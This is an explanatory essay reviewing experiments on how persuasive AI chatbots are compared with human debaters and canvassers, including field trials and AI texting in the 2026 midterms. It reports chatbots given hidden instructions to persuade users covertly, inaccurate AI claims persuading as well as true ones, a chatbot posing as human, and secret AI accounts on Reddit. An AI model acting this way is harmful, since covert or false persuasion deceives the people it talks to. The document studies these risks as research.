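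The shoppers had little to lose, though. Only about a third of them kept their book when offered a dollar instead. Like Mercier's toothpaste buyers, most had no strong reason to resist a recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI could persuade them to choose a sponsored product when making an expensive purchase, such as a house.

### Does a wider channel persuade more?

A conversation persuades more than a single message, but not in proportion to its length. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of chatting. The conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. At the average reading speed Brysbaert reports, 200 words take about 50 seconds, whereas the conversations lasted about nine minutes. The message achieved roughly two-thirds of the effect in about a tenth of the time.

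In the conspiracy experiments that changed one feature at a time, Costello and colleagues found that a single message tailored to the person's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. The plausible range is 58% to 101%, so the conversation may have added nothing beyond what the single message achieved. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from interaction. Any benefit could come from the AI's ability to answer objections as much as from the extra words.

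Keeping the conversation but shortening the AI's replies is a better test of how much the amount of text matters. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to be brief, it wrote an average of 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226. At five characters a word and one bit per character, the AI's text fell from about 6,100 bits to about 2,900. Belief fell by at least as much as it did with the longer replies.

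This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra claim makes the AI more persuasive. The shorter conversations contained 17.7 claims on average instead of 26.2, so at 0.3 points per claim they should have been about 2.6 points less effective. They were about 2.7 points more effective, with a plausible range from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. The two experiments counted claims differently and studied different kinds of belief, so the conflict isn't decisive. But a model that has to be brief probably drops its weakest claims first, and those may have added little to its persuasiveness.

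The quiz experiment had a similar result. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. Liu and colleagues looked for features of the text that might explain Claude's advantage. Once they took other features into account, word count no longer predicted the advantage, but words of total certainty, such as "completely", still did. Choosing a more confident word takes hardly any bandwidth. However, this analysis only found a correlation, and DeepSeek's model used such words even more often than Claude without being more persuasive overall.

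In Salvi and colleagues' shopping experiment, replacing the search page with a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first had no significant effect on how many people chose one (27%). When the researchers told the same chatbot to persuade people, 61% chose a sponsored book. Both groups used the same channel, and only the chatbot's instructions differed.

Video increases the amount of information a persuader can send far more than a longer conversation does. High-definition video carries some 250,000 times as many bits per second as people take in by reading. Yet *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) found that videos changed people's attitudes only slightly more than written versions of the same content. Video did more to convince people that the events shown had really happened, which could matter a great deal to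 a fraudster impersonating someone's boss on a call.

There is much less evidence about AI that speaks or appears on video than about AI that writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) notes that most earlier evaluations of AI persuasion also used text. Recorded political videos have a small advantage over text, but that result may not carry over to a live AI caller, because a recording can't answer questions or adjust its tone when the viewer looks doubtful.

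In these experiments, halving the text did not make people harder to persuade, and video did not make them much easier to persuade. Both effects would be expected if the low bandwidth of language were people's main protection, so the limits on persuasion here seem to lie mainly in what listeners are willing to accept. The bandwidth argument is right that such limits exist but probably wrong about their cause, at least for ordinary changes of opinion. These comparisons varied how much text people received but did not vary its speed alone, and none came close to testing arbitrary control over people.

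### Why the results vary

Pooled studies suggest that language models are about as persuasive as humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a negligible average difference of 0.02 SD between AI and humans. Because the comparison was with human persuaders, a difference near zero doesn't mean that the AI failed to persuade. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, found that AI-written messages did change people's views.

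The average also combines very different experiments. Some used GPT-3 to write a single short message, while others had Claude 3.7 Sonnet hold a conversation. In the quiz experiment, one of the seven, Claude's lead over paid humans was about 0.38 SD. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

The model, the format and the subject together could explain most of those differences, but none of the three was significant by itself. With only 12 results, an analysis with several factors can fit the data well by luck. The literature search also ended in May 2025, so it missed the newer models. The average is best read as a summary of how early language models compared with the people the researchers happened to recruit.

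An earlier and larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments and 53,977 people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, it found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on people's attitudes and actions, but AI was worse at changing their intentions. Results can therefore depend on what researchers measure. Some of the studies in Hölbling's analysis asked people only how effective a message seemed, which is very different from observing what they choose.

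Much of the remaining variation comes from how much people already know and care. A chatbot moved American voters by a couple of points on a choice they had been thinking about for months, but steered an extra 39% of shoppers towards an unfamiliar book. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model of persuasion predicts a similar pattern, since a new interpretation is most persuasive when the listener's own explanation is weak. Neither experiment measures how persuasive AI is in general, because persuasion also depends on the listener and the request.

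### What a short experiment cannot show

Participants in these studies agreed to pay attention, usually for money. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-heavy political conversations with an AI in everyday life, where effects may be much weaker. People in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia (2025), it is unclear whether the results would hold in a real campaign. The opposing side in a campaign would also have its own chatbots.

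Other features of the experiments could make AI look less persuasive than it is. Most gave the model a single conversation with a stranger, so it had no chance to earn trust and no way to offer the person anything or cut them off from other advice. A ten-minute chat reveals little about how much an AI companion could persuade someone over a year. Political effects faded after a month, but that doesn't show that a companion's influence would fade, because it could raise the subject again.

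Researchers can also learn almost nothing about very rare responses from averages of a few thousand people. Suppose 2,000 people talk to an AI and none agrees to do something dangerous. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 15 in 10,000. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to find an ethical way to test about 30,000 people and see none of them agree.

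## An experiment that slowed AI to human writing speed

The most direct test of the bandwidth argument is an experiment that compared how well AI systems and world championship debaters changed people's minds. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters when it could write freely, but did no better than them when researchers cut its messages to human length and delayed them to match human writing speed.

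Kobi Hackenburg, who also led the experiment with 76,977 people, ran this one with colleagues at Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first appeared in June 2026. They changed its title and several numbers in November, so press reports from the summer differ slightly. Clark, for example, reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations, but the current figure is more than three times.

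### Who the AI competed against

The team ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 listeners held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three studies, each conversation was about one of ten British political proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, allowing more immigrants or raising the state pension age. Listeners rated their support on three scales from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something non-political.

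A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes, though listeners could leave after the second turn. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were six leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, though stronger models have since been released. The researchers told the AI persuaders to rely on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in Hackenburg's earlier experiment.

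The human persuaders numbered 295 and came from five groups.

| Group | Who they were | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Members of the public from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research | No selection for skill |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | The tournament, which told them only whether they had got through each round |
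| Elite debaters | World championship debaters | Research in advance, plus about five practice conversations each |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters | The same, plus a coaching tool |
| Professional canvassers | 19 staff from a UK fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations behind them | The list of issues a week in advance |

They also had good reasons to try hard. Experts competed for cash bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers earned £140 an hour on top.

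AI beat every group. It moved opinion about five percentage points further than the elite debaters and about six points further than the canvassers. The canvassers moved opinion about seven points compared with the control group, so the AI's effect was nearly twice theirs.

In the first two studies, fewer listeners dropped out of the AI conversations than the human ones. If the people who left the human persuaders were the ones most open to persuasion, the comparison would overstate the AI's advantage. But that advantage stayed above zero even under worst-case assumptions about who had left.

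### Coaching the debaters

The debaters had practised before the first study without learning how persuasive they were. For the second study, the researchers built them a coaching tool around the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their past conversations, see how much each one had persuaded the listener, and ask what the AI would have written at any point.

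This is about as much help as a human persuader could get without having the AI write the messages. It narrowed the AI's lead to about four points. Debaters who had studied the AI's replies still had to type their own, and having to type held them back.

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to do it. The AI wrote about 294 words almost at once.

### How the researchers slowed the AI down

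Some listeners in the second study therefore talked to an AI working under two limits, which the researchers set using the debaters' messages from the first study:

1. They held back each reply for a human length of time. The delay averaged about 92 seconds and varied from message to message, as a person's would.
2. They told the AI to write about 51 words per message.

Some models exceeded the word limit and others wrote too little, so the researchers measured each model's average word count every day and adjusted its instructions for the next.

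The daily adjustment used a simple formula. If E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of the data already collected, the new target is

(E − pM) ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose a model has averaged 60 words per message after 40% of the data has been collected. Its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring its final average to 51. Only the averages are matched, so any single message could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

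Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to roughly zero.

Listeners' ratings suggest why. The limits lowered their ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. The slower AI also seemed more human to them, which should have made it more persuasive if it had been winning people over through charm.

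### Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes

The researchers used an automated system to pick out every checkable claim and look it up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12.

The number of claims, measured on a scale where each doubling counts equally, accounted for 89% of the differences in how far each group of persuaders, human or AI, moved opinion on average. The figure in Hackenburg's earlier experiment was 44%. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, it made no significant difference whether the persuader was a person or a machine. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so the 89% figure is little help in predicting how any one listener will respond.

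This is better evidence than the earlier experiment's, because here the researchers deliberately restricted how much the AI could say. It still doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, since a 294-word reply also has more room to answer objections.

Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and listeners largely failed to notice the inaccuracies. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

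Costello and colleagues found something similar with conspiracy theories. People who talked with an AI that promoted a theory rated the AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people whose AI argued against the theory.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes at length the psychologist Tom Stafford, who takes a more cheerful view of the main result. He says an AI that persuades by supplying facts "isn't some sinister magic". If persuasion requires evidence, what people can be talked into depends on what a speaker can reasonably claim about the world.

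That would be a real limit if listeners could tell good evidence from bad. But if false claims work as well as true ones, a persuader only needs claims that sound reasonable, which are much easier to find. Persuaders are still limited by what listeners find plausible. They probably couldn't convince people that the monarchy ended last year, but they might convince them that it costs twice as much as it does.

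A listener who receives 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read it and type a reply. A listener who receives 12 claims has 70 seconds for each. Fast delivery may therefore help a persuader both by supplying more reasons and by leaving less time to check each one, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

### How much faster could an AI go?

These figures allow a rough estimate of what an AI could gain by using even more of the channel, though the paper does not include one.

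Going from 12 claims to 37 means doubling the number about 1.6 times, since log<sub>2</sub>(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.62. Slowing the AI down cost it 4.2 points. So if the claims were responsible for the whole loss, each doubling is worth about

4.2 ÷ 1.62 ≈ 2.6 percentage points

On this curve, each claim adds less than the one before. The 13th adds about 0.3 points, which is also the average gain per claim in Hackenburg's earlier experiment, and the 38th adds about 0.1.

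The curve also reduces the conflict with the conspiracy experiment, in which a brief AI persuaded people at least as well as a wordy one. Going from 26.2 claims to 17.7, as the brief AI did, should reduce persuasion by only about 1.5 points, which is about the largest loss consistent with the conspiracy data. Halving an AI's words may be too small a cut to have a noticeable effect, whereas the debaters' pace cut them by more than 80%.

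At Brysbaert's average reading speed of 238 words a minute, the AI's 294-word message takes about 74 seconds to read. A slow reader at 175 words a minute needs 101 seconds. With six turns in 14 minutes, each turn lasts about 140 seconds, so an average reader has about a minute left to think and reply. A debater's 54 words take the same reader only 14 seconds.

| | Debater | Unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
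| Words per message | 54 | 294 |
| Time to read them | 14 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Share of a 140-second turn spent reading | 10% | 53% |

The AI was already using about half the time a listener could spend reading. If the listener did nothing but read, the AI could fit in about 1.9 times as many words. With the same number of claims per word, the extra words would add about 2.4 points.

The AI could also make each claim in fewer words. When the researchers shortened its messages, it lost about 83% of its words but only 68% of its claims, so it used roughly half as many words per claim. An AI that wrote this concisely and without pausing would make about 130 claims in 14 minutes and gain about 4.7 points over the unrestricted AI.

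In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since few people would sit through 130 claims about the state pension without a chance to reply. The calculation also assumes that the curve continues well beyond the tested range. Even with these generous assumptions, using the rest of the channel's bandwidth would add less than five points in a conversation of this length.

### What the tie means for the bandwidth argument

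This result gives the bandwidth argument considerable support. When the AI could deliver no more text than a person, its advantage over the best human persuaders disappeared. The models' other advantages over the debaters, such as knowing far more facts, didn't help them write more persuasive 51-word messages. If their persuasive advantage comes from throughput (the rate at which a persuader delivers words or claims), reading speed limits it, and greater intelligence cannot raise that limit.

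But the tie may understate what an AI can do with few words. The researchers told the slowed AI to use the same fact-heavy strategy as the unrestricted one, even though a word limit weakens that strategy most. The debaters also had hours of practice writing short messages to this kind of listener, whereas nobody trained the AI for the task or tested which instructions work best in 51 words.

Nor were these models enormously more intelligent than a champion debater. A tie between them tells us little about a system that is.

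But real chatbots are not held to 51 words and a 92-second delay. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute for listeners who could read 238. In a text conversation between two people, the writer's speed sets the limit, and most of the reader's capacity goes unused. The AI won by using that capacity. The low bandwidth of language kept the effect from being even larger, but it did not protect these listeners from an AI that persuaded them better than the best humans the researchers could find.

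Low bandwidth seems to limit how much more persuasive an AI can become by saying more in a short conversation, and current chatbots are within a few points of that limit. They can still become more persuasive than people, because people are well below the limit.

People who talk instead of typing may have less of a handicap. At 160 words a minute, the narration speed Zheng and Meister use, a speaker is nearly five times as fast as these debaters were at typing. A doorstep canvasser might therefore close much of the gap, if they could recall enough facts to fill the time. Rapport and body language may also matter more in person. The researchers don't claim that their result extends to speech or face-to-face conversation.

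Some of the gap in the amount of text also comes from the rules of the experiment. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. They also stopped human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. Campaign staff who text voters can paste prepared answers, which would let a person send 294 words as quickly as an AI does. The researchers acknowledge that these restrictions may have slowed the human persuaders.

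If the advantage comes mostly from throughput, anyone with a good chatbot can have it. The researchers point out that this could help small charities and people who represent themselves in court. But when both sides of a dispute use the same few models, the companies that build them gain influence, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. A company that could give one side of every political argument a five-point advantage would have a great deal of power, even though an advantage of that size is nowhere near control over any individual.

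### Giving money away

The fourth study measured how much of a £1 bonus each listener gave to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser. Listeners could give any part of it, and a control group had the same choice after talking about something else. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves.

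The AI raised the average donation by more than ten pence, over three times as much as the canvassers did. It persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated more.

Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven ways the researchers asked about in which a conversation might lead someone to donate, only one of which the researchers had told the AI to use. The gap was largest for how far the conversation had led people to form a definite plan to donate, which a professional fundraiser might be expected to do well.

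Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the researchers overstate this result, because people were deciding about fractions of a pound. That seems fair, since people have little reason to be vigilant over a few pence. AppcoUK's donors had given about £36.50 each on average, and it was their own money rather than a bonus from a researcher.

The donation study also had no slowed-down AI, so it can't show whether throughput explains the AI's success at getting donations, as it may explain its success at changing opinions. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because in earlier work by some of the same researchers, conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, even though they do most to change opinions. If short messages are best at getting people to act, bandwidth would matter even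 less for the kind of influence people worry about most.

### Length, speed and time

The researchers changed the length and speed of the AI's messages together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Testing one AI that sent 294 words after a 92-second wait and another that sent 51 words immediately would help separate the two. If the AI with long, delayed messages kept its lead, the lead would depend on the amount of text, and slowing a chatbot down wouldn't protect anyone willing to wait. If it lost its lead, the delay would be the cause, perhaps because bored listeners stop paying attention.

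Every listener was also a stranger to the persuader, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour to take part. The AI's lead over human strangers may not extend to persuaders the listener already knows, such as friends and doctors. Paid listeners also read the messages they receive. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers persuasiveness the easy part of influencing people and getting their attention the hard part. An advantage that comes from long messages depends especially on attention, since someone who reads only the first two lines of each reply cuts the AI's throughput below a debater's.

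In September 2026 the researchers invited all the listeners back, typically about ten months after the conversations in the first two studies and about five months after those with the canvassers. Most of the change in opinion had faded by then, whether the persuader had been an AI or a person. People from the donation study received a new £1 bonus, and those who had talked with the AI four or five months earlier no longer gave detectably more than the control group.

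The researchers had not originally planned this follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who don't. Still, the fading suggests that a single conversation is a poor way to change someone's mind permanently. The fading matters less if the effect only has to last until a vote next week or until someone types a password in the next five minutes. The researchers call for studies of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

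## Field experiments on persuasion in everyday life

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot quietly argued against its users' views for eight weeks. The chatbot changed those views about a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation did. Field experiments assign people at random, as survey experiments do, but measure persuasion while people go about their lives. Outside a survey, people can change the subject or close the window, so a persuader may never get the chance to make its case.

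### Eight weeks with a quiet persuader

The researchers built their own chatbot, with web search and voice features like those of ChatGPT. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants first spent four weeks using the chatbot for tasks such as planning trips, and those who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. Participants' average trust in the new chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

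The researchers then assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks.

| Group | People | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | A chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening |
| Control | 1,106 | The unmodified chatbot |
| Open conversation | 632 | The unmodified chatbot, then one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their view |

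Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money or automation. The stealth chatbot had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences for or against UBI, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

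Stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the open conversation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an average person would move from the middle of the control group to its 51st percentile after stealth persuasion and to its 64th after the open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion would shift the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The stealth effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no sign that it was building up.

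The weak result wasn't because the models were unable to persuade. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude.

### Where the effect went

Velez and colleagues explain the gap using an old distinction from political science. People have to receive a message before they can accept it, and survey experiments guarantee that they receive it.

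People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each with the chatbot, and only about two of those mentioned UBI. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mentioned at all. The researchers then gave all three groups a daily economics story and some suggested questions about money, but 40% of the stealth group still never saw UBI mentioned. The chatbot would have had fewer chances to persuade people on other subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

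Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction affected only those people, it moved them by 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so a lack of openings can't explain the whole gap.

The effect may also have faded over time, which could explain some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation right after it ended, but someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI weeks before the survey. Among people who had an opening for UBI within a day of the survey, the effect on those the argument reached was about twice as large.

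| Estimate | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Stealth persuasion: people it reached, with an opening within a day of the survey | 0.14 |
| Stealth persuasion: everyone it reached | 0.07 |
| Stealth persuasion: everyone assigned to it | 0.034 |

On these figures, about half the people never received the argument, which halved the effect. Fading halved it again, and even a fresh stealth argument had only about two-fifths of the effect of an open conversation. This breakdown is rough, because people who happen to discuss money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else, and the 0.14 figure has a wide margin of error.

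It isn't surprising that the stealth arguments were weaker. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences naming UBI came to about 54 words, the length of a single message from one of Hackenburg's debaters, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. Over eight weeks, the average person in the stealth group therefore read roughly 120 words about UBI, which takes half a minute. Low bandwidth clearly wasn't what limited this chatbot, since it used so little of the conversation available to it.

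Participants' usual topics gave some of them more openings for persuasion than others. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, yet the first group changed their views no more than the second. Velez and colleagues suggest that brief mentions have little effect. But if every such conversation had the same small effect, one more would shift views by only about 0.03 SD, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

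A trial during the first month suggests that a chatbot can persuade people without telling them it is trying to, if the subject is certain to come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a rosy view and others a balanced one. The rosy version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. The comparison with UBI is loose because the subject was different, but it suggests that the stealth chatbot was limited mainly by how seldom UBI came up, rather than by secrecy.

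### The price of being noticed

A company could create more occasions for persuasion by having its chatbot raise the subject unprompted, but users would notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and news outlets quickly reported it.

People noticed even the restrained version to some extent. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and was 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Its members didn't send detectably fewer messages during the experiment, so the commercial cost is still hypothetical. Outsiders could also catch a company doing this by regularly asking its chatbot the same questions and checking whether the answers change.

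This constrains anyone who wants to shift public opinion in secret. It matters less to an AI that needs one favour from one person, because it can ask openly and give a false reason.

The researchers planned a second survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how long either effect lasted. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for cheaper college fees for undocumented immigrants kept 57% of its effect after five weeks. At that rate, the open conversation about UBI would still have an effect of about 0.2 SD after five weeks, six times the stealth effect.

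Unlike Hackenburg's team, Velez and colleagues did not train their models to persuade. They tested only one issue, which they chose because opinions on it should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month when the persuasion began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the influence of a companion that someone has confided in for years, or of a chatbot that argues its case every day.

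### What human campaigns achieve

Human persuaders also do much worse outside surveys. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and left others alone. Its best estimate of the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero.

Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer, which leaves a canvasser with little to add. Field experiments have found exceptions. Contact long before election day could change people's preferences, but the change faded before they voted. Campaigns also had some success when their opponent held unusually unpopular positions and they put a lot of effort into finding voters who might switch.

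So a result near zero for AI in a general election wouldn't show that AI is less persuasive than people. It would also make AI's lead over professional canvassers in paid conversations less impressive, because doubling an effect of zero doesn't increase it.

Conversations in the field can change minds. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports an experiment in which 56 canvassers went to the doors of 501 voters in South Florida. Some voters had a conversation of about ten minutes about transgender people, in which the canvasser asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. The rest talked about recycling. Prejudice fell among the first group and was still lower three months later. Those voters also became more supportive of a nondiscrimination law, even after seeing arguments against the law.

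Ten minutes of speech was therefore enough to change an attitude that people often regard as deep-seated. Much of the material came from the voters' own memories, which shows how a short message can draw on what the listener already knows.

Several differences could explain why persuasion succeeded in Florida but failed in general elections. The Florida conversations were longer than most campaign contact, they concerned a group of people rather than a candidate, and voters had probably heard fewer arguments about the subject. We can't tell which difference mattered most. It's also unclear whether an AI could repeat the result by text, because Hackenburg's models were less persuasive when told to use this style of canvassing than when told simply to be persuasive.

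### Getting people to listen

In all these experiments, the persuader first had to get someone to open the door, read the text or raise the right subject. This limit is separate from bandwidth, because more bandwidth would not help persuade someone who isn't listening.

To measure how many people would listen to a chatbot, Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's social networks offering $1 to anyone who had a conversation with theirs. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. A feature in *Science* made the figure better known in August 2026. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) summarises the feature as reporting that 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI.

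That makes it sound as if more than 8,000 people considered the offer and turned it down, when they only saw an advertisement while scrolling. People ignore most advertisements, whatever they are for, so the test shows that recruiting strangers this way is hard, not that people are especially unwilling to discuss politics with an AI.

Chen and colleagues calculate that, even at a rate of 0.9%, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If each conversation had a 5% chance of winning a vote, the conversations would win about 57,000 votes spread across the country.

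Chen and colleagues also estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $74 per vote, compared with $100 for video advertising. Simon cites nearly the same figures as evidence that persuasion has become very cheap. But the comparison favours the chatbot, because it assumes that a conversation is as effective in real life as in a survey, while a video keeps only 1% of the effect it has in a survey. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much a video would keep, the median answer was 14%. At that rate, video advertising would cost about $7 per vote, far less than the chatbot.

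The experts' guess was reasonable for a different kind of persuasion. In the UBI experiment, stealth persuasion had about 9% of the effect of the open conversation.

Unlike low bandwidth, people's lack of interest is a limit that a more capable AI might overcome. However intelligent an AI is, it can't make people read much faster, but it may well be able to make them want to read. Good novelists and talk-show hosts already hold people's interest with ordinary language.

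It also protects people unevenly. Few users bring up immigration with a chatbot, so a company that wants to use one to change their views on it has to wait for the subject to come up or risk being noticed raising it. But when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband, take a medicine or trust a colleague, they have raised the subject themselves and are already paying attention, so the chatbot can influence the decision just by answering.

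### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns tried AI persuasion on a large scale before the November 2026 midterm elections by having chatbots text with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a person usually wrote and sent the first text, and the AI took over if the voter replied. Convos, one company selling the service, advised clients to keep the opening to a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chief executive told NPR that the bots answer within 30 seconds in any language. The bots also record what voters say they want, and campaigns use this to shape later messages.

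CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters. He said he wanted to help people feel listened to. Other campaigns also instructed their bots to change voters' minds.

The available numbers are about replies. Vector Political, another of these companies, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people answer its texts, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more messages. Tadepalli cites a less successful campaign, in which 1.7% of voters replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. The figures per 100,000 voters are as follows.

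| | Vector Political | Campaign cited by Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who reply | 5,000–10,000 | 1,700 |
| Voters who have a long conversation | 500–2,000 | 170–340 |
| Votes gained if long conversations move 2% of them | 10–40 | 3–7 |

The last row is my rough estimate. I took the shift of about two points that Lin and colleagues found among American voters and treated it as a change in votes. The estimate could be too high, since many people who chat with a campaign's bot for an hour already support the candidate. Even a gain of 40 votes per 100,000 would matter only in an extremely close race.

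Company figures and reply rates can't show whether the texts changed any votes. To find out, a campaign would have to text a random half of its list and compare how the two halves voted or answered a later survey. Vendors have little reason to run such a test if it might show that their product doesn't work. Vector Political told NPR that its clients preferred not to discuss their use of AI.

Some people in the industry did not want to use it. Nathan Rifkin, whose company runs texting for progressive groups, worried that a bot speaking as the candidate might give false information or that voters might trick it into saying something horrific. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a bot. This disclosure may not make the bots less persuasive, because Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said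 it was an AI or claimed to be human.

### The dispute over what the gap means

Tadepalli thinks the lack of visible effects settles the question, at least for now. If AI persuasion were as powerful as experiments suggest, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it successfully, and he finds no sign that they are.

Part of Tadepalli's case concerns the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

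This argument is weak. We can learn little about conversations that answer a voter's objections from the effect of an advertisement, even one made with AI. Polls also miss by several points for many other reasons, such as who turns out to vote, and a four-point error in one direction could easily hide a one-point effect in the other.

Tadepalli's evidence on foreign propaganda is more persuasive. In 2024 OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The models have improved a lot since then, and the most successful operations may be the ones nobody has discovered. Still, these operators were willing to lie and had no ethics board, and they failed at the first step, which was getting an audience.

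Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, largely agrees, but adds that changing someone's existing view is even harder than getting their attention. Simon also notes that these obstacles hinder helpful persuasion, such as encouraging people to stop smoking, as much as they hinder propaganda.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, judges that AI is currently somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, which is lower than experiments alone would suggest. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to results from "quite contrived set-ups", though with moderate uncertainty.

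Linch and Simon disagree partly because they define persuasion differently. Linch includes grabbing attention, building relationships and inventing ideologies, so by that definition an AI that nobody listens to is a poor persuader. Simon treats getting attention as a separate obstacle that a good persuader may still fail to overcome. They could agree on every fact and still disagree about how persuasive AI is. Simon's definition is more helpful for the bandwidth argument because it separates how well an AI can persuade someone who is listening from how it gets people to listen.

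Linch also describes a case in which AI did better in the field than in a laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, appeared to change people's minds more often than about 98% of human users. When OpenAI had paid people to rate arguments that the same model wrote for such posts, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

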